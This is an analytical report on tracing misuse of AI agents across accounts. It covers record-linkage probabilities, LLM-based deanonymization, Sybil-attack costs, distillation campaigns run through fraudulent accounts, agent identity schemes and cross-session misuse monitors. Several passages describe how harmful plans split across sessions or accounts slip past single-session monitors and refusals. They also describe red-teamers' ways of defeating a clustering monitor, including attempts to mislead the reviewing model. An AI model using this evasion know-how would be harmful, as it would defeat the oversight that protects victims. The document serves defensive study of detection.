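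The 99.8 percent in the example is correct only if strangers agree on each field independently. Many of the 5 million pairs of unrelated accounts that share a card would belong to colleagues, who also tend to share a network and working hours and may copy prompts from each other. If half of the 5 million pairs share a network block, a tenth of those also share prompt text, and 80 percent of those keep the same hours, then about 200,000 innocent pairs agree on all four fields. The independent model predicts half a pair. With 259 true matches alongside the innocent pairs, the probability that a pair agreeing on all four fields is a true match falls from 99.8 percent to about 0.13 percent. It would be only 0.7 percent even if every campaign pair that shared a card also agreed on the other three fields.

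Fellegi and Sunter expected their method to be "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files contain enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison that partly supports this. Allowing for dependence made little difference when the fields identified people well, but improved the results when they didn't. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns that the problem is particularly serious if all the fields are highly correlated.

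Dependence between fields often distorts the probabilities more than the ranking. A pair that agrees on four fields will usually still rank above a pair that agrees on two, so an investigator can use the scores to decide where to look first. An overseer must separately decide how sure to be before acting on a link, and that decision requires accurate probabilities. One remedy is to treat network, card and hours as a single field with its own m and u for each combination, which requires more data. Another is to remove known companies and resellers before scoring.

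*FlexRL* (2026) notes in a review of linkage methods that the model also treats pairs as independent, although they share records. If a campaign pays for ten accounts with a florist's stolen card, the florist's account matches all ten on the card, and the model would count ten separate coincidences even though a single theft explains them all.

### Fields that the suspect chooses

Unlike a person who misspells a name on a birth certificate, a campaign's operator may be trying to prevent linkage, and controls some of the fields directly. If every account in the example had its own card, m for the card would drop to zero. The best remaining pattern, agreement on the other three fields, would give a probability of 1.7 percent, and no pair would reach a reviewer. New cards and accounts take money or effort to get, and how much depends on the vendor's sign-up checks.

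Even large operators still leave traces that link their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns that collected Claude's answers to train other companies' models. The accounts in the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, which involved more than 150,000 exchanges, had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also used network addresses and request metadata to attribute the campaigns, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. These are much the same fields as in the example. It is hard to coordinate many accounts to act as one service without producing a pattern.

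Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, give a rough idea of how often such signals occur in public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched 27,270 agents for signs of shared control, such as duplicate posts, similar posting times and numbered names. It found at least one sign for 3,734 agents, or 13.7 percent, but three or more for only 20. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) grouped agents by name alone and put 31 percent of 22,020 agents into batches of three or more.

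Some of these signals have a high u. One of the largest batches consisted of 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which many unrelated people might choose. In the largest operation in *Agents in the Wild*, 136 agents made 2,411 identical posts of a line of code for minting a digital token. One operator may have run them all, but anyone who wanted the token might have had to post the same line. Adding up signals counts a shared name as much as a shared paragraph. Match weights would count them differently, but only if someone measured m and u.

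### Matching accounts with language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the Fellegi-Sunter model to the logs of AI agents, so the values of m and u for a vendor's accounts are unknown, at least outside the vendors. The closest evidence comes from studies that use language models to match accounts by what people write. The Fellegi-Sunter model is weakest on text, since Splink's developers say Splink is not designed for a single column of loose words.

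Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account's posts reveal about the person, such as job, city and interests.
2. A search compares the summaries by meaning and shortlists the most similar candidates.
3. A reasoning model picks the best candidate from the shortlist, or none.
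4. The system estimates its confidence in each match, so that the user can discard weak ones.

In one test, the system searched about 89,000 candidates for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of the reported matches were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. The similarity search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method based on structured attributes found 0.1 percent. In a harder test, which used only film reviews from different Reddit communities, the system found 2.8 percent. More text helped a great deal. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of matches were correct, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

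These people were probably easy to find. The Hacker News users had linked their LinkedIn profiles publicly, and Lermen and colleagues removed the links for the test. In the Reddit tests, each pair was made by splitting one account, whose owner had no reason to disguise either half.

Most of the tests also gave every account a true partner, whereas only one account in 1,000 has any in the vendor's search. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a partner, a version of their system would still find about 9 percent of partners, with 90 percent of its matches correct.

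That estimate needs more data than Lermen and colleagues had. If one account in 1,000 has a partner, a million accounts include 1,000 with partners, and the system would find 90 of them. For 90 percent of its matches to be right, it could make only ten false matches among the other 999,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested about 5,000 accounts without partners, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if none of the 5,000 produced a false match, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, the system would make about 600 false matches and 90 correct ones, so only 13 percent of its matches would be right.

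Conversations with AI systems are shorter than most people's posting histories. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vendor could recognise its customers when a relay service hides their accounts. One of their datasets, SWE-Chat, contains developers' conversations with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, so this study comes closest to a test on agent logs. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names, then matched each new conversation to earlier ones by similarity.

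With the most recent history available, the method identified 50 to 75 percent of the known SWE-Chat users, counting a user as identified if at least one of their conversations was matched correctly. That result comes from only about 30 users, and the method also wrongly matched up to 10 percent of unknown users to known ones. On WildChat, a larger collection of ordinary chats, it identified about 10 percent of known users at the same false-alarm rate. A 10 percent false-alarm rate is far too high for a search through a million accounts, because it would implicate about 100,000 innocent ones.

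Pham and colleagues also grouped conversations by author without knowing any names. Their score combines the share of a conversation's group that comes from the same author with the share of that author's conversations that the group contains. Perfect grouping scores 1. Their methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, against 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. On WildChat, putting all conversations connected by a chain of links into one group did slightly better than more elaborate methods.

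Using software to rewrite the prompts and hide their style made almost no difference to identification, so the method presumably relies more on what people ask about than on how they write. A developer who works on the same program for months is easy to recognise, but the method could mistake a colleague on that program for the same person. Shared topics also caused NeuroTaint's worst false alarms.

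The newest models can sometimes name a text's author without other writing to compare it with. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts without web access or a list of candidates. The model named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, and the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time.

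This works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but under 2 percent of texts by authors it rated as unfamiliar. An overseer might therefore identify a security researcher with a popular blog who turns to crime, but not a fraudster who has published nothing. False accusations are also more likely to fall on well-known people, because theirs are the names the model can produce.

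*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests AI agents on similar tasks and has them return the supporting evidence along with the name. An investigator should insist on this evidence too, because a name with only a confidence score is a lead, and a person needs the matching details to check it against billing records.

### When the style belongs to the model

All these studies match text that people wrote, but much of the text in an agent's log comes from a model, which has its own style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a classifier distinguished code by five models with 95.4 percent accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies they tested, accuracy was at most 35 percent, and Opus 5.5 usually mistook text from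 Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

Recognising the model helps a victim or an outside investigator decide which vendor to ask, but it doesn't help the vendor, whose customers all use its models. If half the accounts in a search use the same model, two unrelated accounts will share its style at least a quarter of the time. Agreement on style can then add a weight of at most 2, no more than active hours did. An overseer who mistook the model's style for an operator's own would link thousands of unrelated accounts.

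A person's writing style also becomes harder to recognise when a model rewrites their text. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained a program to identify which of 50 bloggers wrote a post. It was right for 81.5 percent of the original posts, but for only 15 percent after a model rewrote them to sound clearer and more professional. The rewriting also made the posts more alike.

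In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off near 50 percent no matter how many the program was given. For news articles, however, rewriting lowered accuracy only from 71 to 70 percent, because each journalist covered a fixed subject and rewriting doesn't change the subject.

The prompts a person typed are more useful to an overseer linking records than the replies, and the subject matter may still provide a link when the style doesn't. In the invoice fraud, the agent wrote the letter, so its phrasing would resemble that of every other polite letter from the same model. The man's instructions might still contain a phrase of his own or the wholesaler's name. If an orchestrator had written the instructions instead, the wholesaler's name would be the only clue left.

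## Dealing with fresh identities

Record linkage works only when accounts have something in common. An operator who expects an investigation can open a new account for each step, with a new email address and a new card. Posing as many entities in this way is called a *Sybil attack*. Services mostly try to prevent it by making each identity take money or effort to create, or by tying each identity to a person. Either choice affects what an overseer can trace later.

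### Why separate identities are hard to verify

The term "Sybil attack" comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer systems, in which computers cooperate directly with each other. According to the summary in *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), Douceur showed that without a central authority, such a system cannot in general prevent one entity from presenting several identities.

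Douceur assumed that computers get information about each other only from the messages they exchange. To check that two identities are separate, a computer has to make both do demanding work, such as solving a puzzle. If the slowest honest machine needs a minute to solve the puzzle, a machine 50 times as fast can solve 50 in that minute and pass as 50 participants. If the checks happen one after another, even a slow machine can pass any number of them, because it can reuse the same processor. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, since an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for the rest.

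The attack would fail if everyone had about the same resources and took the test at the same moment. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

How far Douceur's result applies to AI agents depends on who governs them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can issue the identities itself. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules and could agree on a common registry. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority, so the result applies in full.

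A vendor is a central authority for its own accounts, but it can refuse someone a second account only if it recognises the person. If it asks only for a phone number or a card, it is again testing resources, much as the computers in Douceur's paper do.

### Using scarce trust links

SybilGuard, published by Haifeng Yu and colleagues in 2006, relies on the fact that creating false accounts is easier than gaining real people's trust. It treats accounts as points in a graph and links two accounts when their owners say they know each other. An attacker can create thousands of false accounts and link them all together, but must deceive a real person for each link to an honest account.

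Suppose 10,000 honest accounts have 100,000 links among them, and an attacker has tricked five people into linking to false accounts. A random walk that starts among the honest accounts has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of crossing to the false ones at each step. A walk of 1,000 steps therefore stays among honest accounts about 97.5 percent of the time.

SybilGuard uses a variant in which each account fixes in advance where a walk arriving by a given link will go next. An honest account accepts a newcomer if their walks meet. Walks from false accounts must enter the honest part through one of the five links, and those that enter by the same link follow the same path from there. This limits how many false accounts the honest ones accept, however many the attacker creates.

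The limit is loose because it allows roughly one false account per step of the walk for each deceptive link, or about 5,000 in this example. SybilLimit, a 2008 successor, cut the number of false accounts accepted about 200-fold in experiments on a network of a million accounts. SybilInfer uses random walks to estimate the probability that each account is false. All three methods need the honest accounts to be well connected, because a small honest community with few outside links looks much like a group of false accounts.

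New agent accounts usually have no such graph. A vendor's customers deal with the vendor and have no reason to vouch for each other, and a new sub-agent is linked only to the agent that started it. Agents on a network such as Moltbook can easily follow one another, so those links are poor evidence of trust. A vendor could create a graph by requiring invitations from existing customers, but someone who stole an old account would get its links too.

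### When one phone number pays for five accounts

Most services require a resource for each identity instead, such as a phone number. Maleki and colleagues examine what happens when several identities can share that resource, which they call *identity amortization*. Suppose one unit of the resource costs K and supports up to m identities, and each identity also has a cost c of its own, such as a new email address. The cost of g identities is then

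- g × (K + c) if each has its own resource
- K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c if they share, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

With K = 1.00, c = 0.20 and m = 5, a hundred identities cost 120 without sharing. With sharing, they need 20 units of the resource, so the total is 20 + 20 = 40. A service that assumed 120 would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of three. Limiting each unit to two identities would raise the cost to 70, and limiting it to one would raise the cost to 120.

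The overestimate for the whole group can't exceed a factor of m, which is 5 here, but it can be larger for a single extra identity. An attacker whose latest phone number can still be used to register another account pays 0.20 for that account, a sixth of the expected 1.20.

Sharing a resource among identities doesn't always save money, because a resource that supports only one identity may be cheaper. Maleki and colleagues illustrate this with prices that an earlier study of Google accounts reported for 2013–14. A code that verified one account cost $0.14, and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. They assume that a card supports five accounts, since 58 percent of the abusive accounts used phone numbers with at least five accounts. The email address and a solved CAPTCHA added $0.0057 per account.

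At the higher SIM price, three codes cost as much as one card, so sharing a card saves money only from the fourth account onward. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes and $5.38 with shared cards, so assuming separate codes overestimates the cost by a factor of about 1.6. At the lower SIM price, the shared cost falls to $2.02 and the factor rises to 4.3. The cheapest verified accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.1457 needed to verify one separately, which suggests that sellers shared numbers or had found a cheaper resource.

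These figures describe the market as it was more than ten years ago. If only the verification-code prices are updated, to 2024–25 values, the overestimate ranges from 1.18 to 4.32.

Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, had a similar problem with internet addresses. It limits how many relays, the servers that carry its traffic, can run at one address. In 2023 it raised this limit from two to four and then to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculated what an attacker would need to control a quarter of the relays that help users find hidden services. With 2,814 honest relays, the attacker would need 938 of its own, which would require 469 addresses at two relays per address but only 118 at eight.

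The change lowered the calculated cost by 8 to 72 percent, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay. If an address costs five times as much, the reduction is 53.5 percent. The number of honest relays later grew, which offset some of the reduction. The calculation doesn't show that anyone exploited the new limit.

### The case for a cap on sharing

Raising the price of identities can hurt honest users more than attackers. The table shows the effects of several measures in the phone example, where an attacker wants 60 accounts, an honest user wants one, and SIM cards cost $0.42 each.

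| Measure | Added cost for the attacker | Added cost for the honest user | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification codes cost one cent more | $0 | $0.01 | 1.74 |
| Each account costs one cent more | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 |
| SIM cards cost one cent more | $0.12 | $0 | 1.59 |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 | 1.32 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 | 1.00 (none) |

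Raising the code price affects only the honest user, because the attacker buys SIM cards. A cap of three accounts per number removes all the advantage of sharing a number, at no cost to the honest user. If the service charged more for each account instead, it would have to make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive just to reduce the overestimate to 1.2.

The cap burdens people who legitimately need several accounts on one number, an effect Maleki and colleagues don't model. They also leave out the reuse of numbers over time. A fraudster who could free a number after each verification and use it again a month later would pay less than the formula predicts.

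Even a perfect cap wouldn't deter someone with a small plan. The man in the invented invoice fraud needs three accounts, which cost 44 cents in total at the old prices. An operator who wanted 24,000 accounts would pay about $3,500 without sharing, which is little for a company that wants to copy a leading AI model.

A cap may also make tracing harder. A shared phone number links five accounts, but if the vendor allows only one account per number, a determined operator buys five numbers and that link is lost. A vendor that cares more about tracing than about raising an operator's costs might do better to allow some sharing and keep a record of it. Maleki and colleagues point out that shared resources can help a service group identities, but warn that people who share a resource may not be under common control.

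### Linking the accounts used for distillation

The largest networks of false accounts that a vendor has described in detail were used for *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it.

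These services replace each banned account with a new one. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. As with other resellers, linking its accounts would identify only the service.

Besides signals such as payment methods and network addresses, Anthropic looked at what the accounts asked for. A single prompt asking for a careful data analyst looks harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

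Finding the company behind the accounts took further evidence. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and metadata from the DeepSeek campaign led to specific researchers. An operator can buy new cards and addresses more easily than it can hide a campaign's purpose. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

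In September, Anthropic described more campaigns and gave enough figures to work out how busy the average account was:

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
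| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba's campaign but would have missed Moonshot's, because its accounts averaged six requests a day, which is ordinary use. The averages for both campaigns count only the traffic that Anthropic attributed to them, so the accounts may have sent more requests in total.

New accounts can also have links to old ones. The reseller's account in the orthopoxvirus case was opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, but its logins came through proxies also used by an account farm Anthropic had already banned. Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections as proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which all make such a match less likely.

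Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often it linked an ordinary customer to a campaign.

### Binding an agent to an accountable owner

An overseer would have less to infer if each agent came with proof of who was responsible for it. Engineers have proposed several kinds of proof, but each can fail when someone else obtains the credential.

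| Binding | What it proves | If stolen | If rented or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Someone passed an identity check for this account | The trace leads to the victim | The trace leads to the registered holder, who may not know what the others did |
| Delegated credential | The holder gave an agent certain permissions for a certain time | It works until it expires or the holder cancels it | The trace leads to the holder, but can't separate agents that use the same credential |
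| Agent identifier with a key | Whoever acted had the agent's key | The thief can pose as the agent | Every copy looks like the same agent |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct person enrolled | The thief gains one identity | Operators can pay people to enrol, one identity each |
| Attested hardware | A genuine device holds the key, and sometimes that it runs a known program | The key is hard to copy, but the thief can use the device | Everyone who uses the device looks the same |

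**Verified accounts** are the simplest option, and vendors can already require them. Verification would have connected the man's three accounts if he had used his own documents. It would do less against a company that uses another company to hide its identity. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. A check of the company register might confirm that the shell company exists without revealing who controls it.

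Attackers who use stolen keys avoid the check altogether. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals spent about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations.

**Delegated credentials** limit how long such a theft is useful. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system in which a central registry records each agent under its user's name. Before one agent can contact another, this happens:

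1. The registry checks whether the receiving agent's owner allows the contact, and if so releases a one-time key.
2. The two agents use that key to agree on a shared secret.
3. The receiving agent issues a token that expires after a set time or number of requests.
4. The sending agent attaches the token to each request, and has to return to the registry for a new key once the token runs out.

If an agent copies itself without registering the copy, the copy has the same identity and rights as the original. An investigator can still trace the copy's actions to the right user, but the registry can't show which copy acted. An owner who notices misuse can deactivate the agent. In tests, the system added less than 0.6 percent to the time agents took to finish their tasks.

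SAGA requires every agent to be registered under a unique identifier. This prevents two agents from having the same name, but it doesn't stop one person from registering many agents, so Syros and colleagues go too far when they say it prevents Sybil attacks. SAGA identifies users by email address and relies on an outside service to confirm that they are human. Unless that service also recognises people it has seen before, someone with three email addresses can register as three users. Syros and colleagues assumed in their tests that attackers could neither bypass the human check nor steal a user's login, so the tests provide no evidence about either.

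**Agent identifiers** may include information about the agent's software. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a delegation from a human owner. They note that the fingerprint alone can't identify an agent, because thousands of agents may run the same model. The key does distinguish agents, but anyone can generate a new one for free. Accountability therefore depends on the delegation, and the owner may be identified only by an email address.

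*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to verify who is operating an agent and what code it is running. A key alone can't prove either, because a thief who has it can run different software and still produce valid signatures. The system stores a template of the owner's face with the agent and publishes a fingerprint of the agent's code on a blockchain. The agent then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which others can check without seeing the private data behind it, covering the face match, the agent's configuration and each step the agent carries out.

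On an ordinary computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. An agent that took 50 steps, at about 38 seconds a step, would need more than half an hour of computing just for the proofs. That might be acceptable for a large payment but not for routine office work.

The face check also has a possible weakness. The proof shows that two lists of numbers, one from the camera and one from the stored template, are similar enough. Software that obtained the template could submit it as both lists, which would match perfectly. To prevent this, the camera would have to authenticate its own picture. Even then, the owner could pass the check and let someone else give the instructions.

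**Proof of personhood** aims to give each person exactly one identity without necessarily revealing a name. In one version, the *pseudonym party*, everyone who wants a token attends an event in person at the same time. This satisfies both of Douceur's unrealistic conditions, because everyone has exactly one body and takes the test at the same moment. People can still sell their tokens afterwards. The studio behind the fake dating apps hired real people to make live video calls to its victims, and an operator could presumably hire people to pass a vendor's checks too. But each person would provide only one identity, so getting 20,000 accounts would be much harder than it is with phone numbers.

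**Attested hardware** relies on a chip that can sign a statement about itself, and sometimes about the program it runs, using a key that is hard to copy to another machine. However, this method counts devices instead of people, and one person can buy many devices. If a service allows several accounts per device, the device becomes another resource that an attacker can share across accounts.

None of these methods establishes who wanted the harm done. An overseer would probably benefit most from combining a verified owner with short-lived delegated credentials, because the owner can be questioned and the short lifetime limits the damage if credentials are stolen. Proof of personhood would make large networks more expensive, but if it hides the owner's name, an investigator needs another way to find the owner.

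### Standards for agent identity

The general building blocks for these systems are more developed than the rules for agents. The W3C has finished standards for identifiers that people can create without a central registrar and for digitally signed credentials. Companies already use SPIFFE, an industry standard that gives each piece of running software an identity, though Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container, not the model inside. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents publish descriptions of themselves and authenticate each other, but Syros and colleagues note that it cannot enforce an owner's rules about who may contact an agent.

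Much of the agent-specific work is on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. One proposal, ERC-8004, sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. Another, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents were final. Some unfinished standards are already in use, so this count measures how settled the rules are more than how widely developers have adopted them.

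A registry doesn't stop Sybil attacks when agents can register for almost nothing. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name, and its operator loses only any trust the old name had earned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

### The burden on honest and anonymous users

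Identity checks affect everyone, but the worst offenders have the most resources to get around them. Maleki and colleagues cite a study that found the same problem with email. It concluded that making senders do heavy computations wouldn't stop spam, because spammers had access to many hijacked computers. Computations heavy enough to deter them would also have burdened legitimate senders.

Identity checks can expose users who need to stay anonymous. A journalist protecting a source might use a proxy, a disposable email address and a virtual card, as Alibaba's accounts did. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. A dissident in one of these countries may have good reasons not to hand over a passport.

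Vendors can respond by checking only some users. Anthropic's approach spares most customers, but it depends on how well signs of abuse distinguish fraudsters from people who value privacy. Vendors can also reserve checks for their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argues that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Limiting checks to such capabilities leaves ordinary office tasks open to anonymous users, including those who want to forge invoices.

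Some designs place more of the burden on attackers. The cap on sharing puts less of it on people who need only one account. Maleki and colleagues also mention defences that make every participant use computing power, but honest participants use far less than the attacker during a serious attack.

Alternatively, a service can check a fact about someone without learning their name. In Lin and colleagues' system, an approved institution verifies a person's documents and issues a signed credential. The person can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are real, or over 18, without revealing anything else. Users still have to trust the institution, which knows who they are, and people without documents remain excluded.

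Such a credential could also help an overseer who only needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. The institution could give each person a permanent pseudonym for each vendor, so someone who opened three accounts with one vendor would have the same pseudonym on all three. The vendor could link the accounts without knowing the person's name, and a court could order the institution to reveal the name if there was evidence of a crime. But if the pseudonyms differ between vendors, as privacy would require, they wouldn't help link accounts in a campaign that uses several vendors.

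## Judging whether linked actions form a harmful plan

An overseer who links all three accounts in the invented invoice fraud gets a list of six office jobs. An honest bookkeeper could produce much the same list, so the overseer still has to decide whether the jobs are parts of a fraud. A vendor has far too many sessions for people to read, so it has to automate most of this judgment. Some automated methods start from accounts that record linkage has already joined, while others look for links and harm at the same time.

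### Why a monitor of single sessions misses the harm

Vendors can use a second language model as a *monitor*, which reads a session and scores how suspicious it looks. Suppose a monitor blocks any session that scores above 0.8. If the six sessions of the fraud score between 0.1 and 0.4, it blocks none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would stop the fraud but also block many legitimate invoices.

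A more accurate monitor might not help, because a session that lays out an invoice for a fraudster can be identical to one for an honest firm. The evidence comes from the combination of sessions. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to a fraud are 1 to 10,000, and each of its six sessions is four times as likely to appear in a fraud as in an honest account. One session raises the probability of fraud to about 0.04 percent. If the sessions are independent, all six multiply the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096 and raise the probability to about 29 percent, which is too low to justify a ban but more than enough to justify a closer look.

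This calculation uses the same arithmetic as match weights and has the same weakness, because it treats the signals as independent. A firm that really has changed banks will write to its customers about it, send invoices and track the payments. The six signals therefore tend to occur together in honest accounts too, so the true probability is lower than 29 percent.

Whether a model refuses also depends on how much of the plan it can read. Isak and Dressman gave nine models the same harmful objectives in different ways. The models gave enough help for an attempt to count as a success 18.7 percent of the time when everything came in one prompt, 26 percent when it came over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part had its own session. The increase is an average across the models, and at least two showed no meaningful rise.

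Harmless pieces of information can also combine to cause harm. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes agents that each answer a harmless question, such as one about a location or someone's role. A person who collects the answers can work out an identity or a health condition that no single agent revealed.

### Adding up suspicion across accounts

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that looks for related requests from any account. It handles each new request as follows:

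1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software compares that list with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
4. It stores the text and score with the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
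5. It calls another language model if the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions.
6. That model reads the most suspicious texts in the cluster together, then allows or refuses the new request.

The software measures a cluster's suspicion by adding up only its highest scores, because adding all of them would mostly flag popular tasks. Suppose it adds the top three and calls for a review when they total more than 1.2. If four accounts send similar requests that score 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, the top three add up to 1.35 and trigger a review, although no request came close to 0.8. A cluster of 500 harmless requests that score 0.1 each would total 50, but its top three add up to only 0.3, so it would not trigger a review.

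Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on the attack system described earlier, with the orchestrator outside the monitor's view. They mixed the sub-agents' conversations into recorded harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents and web browsing. They used 50 attack tasks and drew a new sample of harmless traffic five times. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

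| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, stricter settings | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, stricter settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The clusters helped at both ratios and also sped up detection. In the slowest cases at 100 to one, the attack completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under a standard monitor.

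The standard monitor did surprisingly well, given that the paper calls it "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse. A campaign consists of many conversations, and one refusal was enough to count as a catch. The test therefore measures whether the monitor interrupts a campaign, not whether it finds every conversation in it. An investigator trying to reconstruct the campaign could start from the other sessions in the cluster, but the test doesn't show how many of those belong to it.

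The false positives are also a problem at scale. If harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 100 to one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations has 27,200 harmless ones, and a false positive rate of 1.47 percent means refusals in about 400 of them. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks. All these figures come from hacking exercises judged by gpt-4.1-mini, an old model.

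Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues had the monitor consult several clusters at once and limited which examples the second model reads.

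In the same exercise, the monitor caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reused versions of the same attempt under different accounts. It also caught 82 percent of the sessions in which someone tried to mislead the reviewing model itself. Brown and colleagues still expect a determined enough attacker to get some of the work done unnoticed.

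This design depends on a plan's steps resembling each other and at least some of them looking suspicious. Hacking tasks against one target usually meet both conditions. The steps of the invoice fraud would probably land in separate clusters, with the letter about bank details among similar letters from honest firms and the spreadsheet among other spreadsheets. In distillation, the data-analyst prompts that Anthropic received from hundreds of accounts would cluster together, but if each one scored near zero, even the highest scores wouldn't trigger a review. A vendor would have to look for an unusual number of similar requests instead.

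### Recording which components a customer has obtained

Isak and Dressman's method, called Magnet, is better suited to steps that look nothing alike. Experts first list the components that each known type of attack requires. A language model then reads what the agent produced in each session and marks which components are present. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts if the user obtained it in any session. If the user has a large enough share of the components for any attack type, Magnet flags the account.

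Suppose an attack needs components A to E, and Magnet flags anyone with at least three of the five. One user has three sessions:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E | Obtained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, D |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, D |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A, B, D, E |

No session contains more than two components, but the user has four after the third session, and Magnet flags the account. Session 2 adds nothing because the user already had D. A thousand harmless sessions in between would not change the result, but they would pull an average suspicion score towards zero. An investigator can also see why Magnet flagged the account by looking up which session supplied each component.

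Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another, which they call a compression detector, picked the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled descriptions of attacks and judged those together. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, assuming half the scenarios were attacks.

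| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks found, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 selected messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
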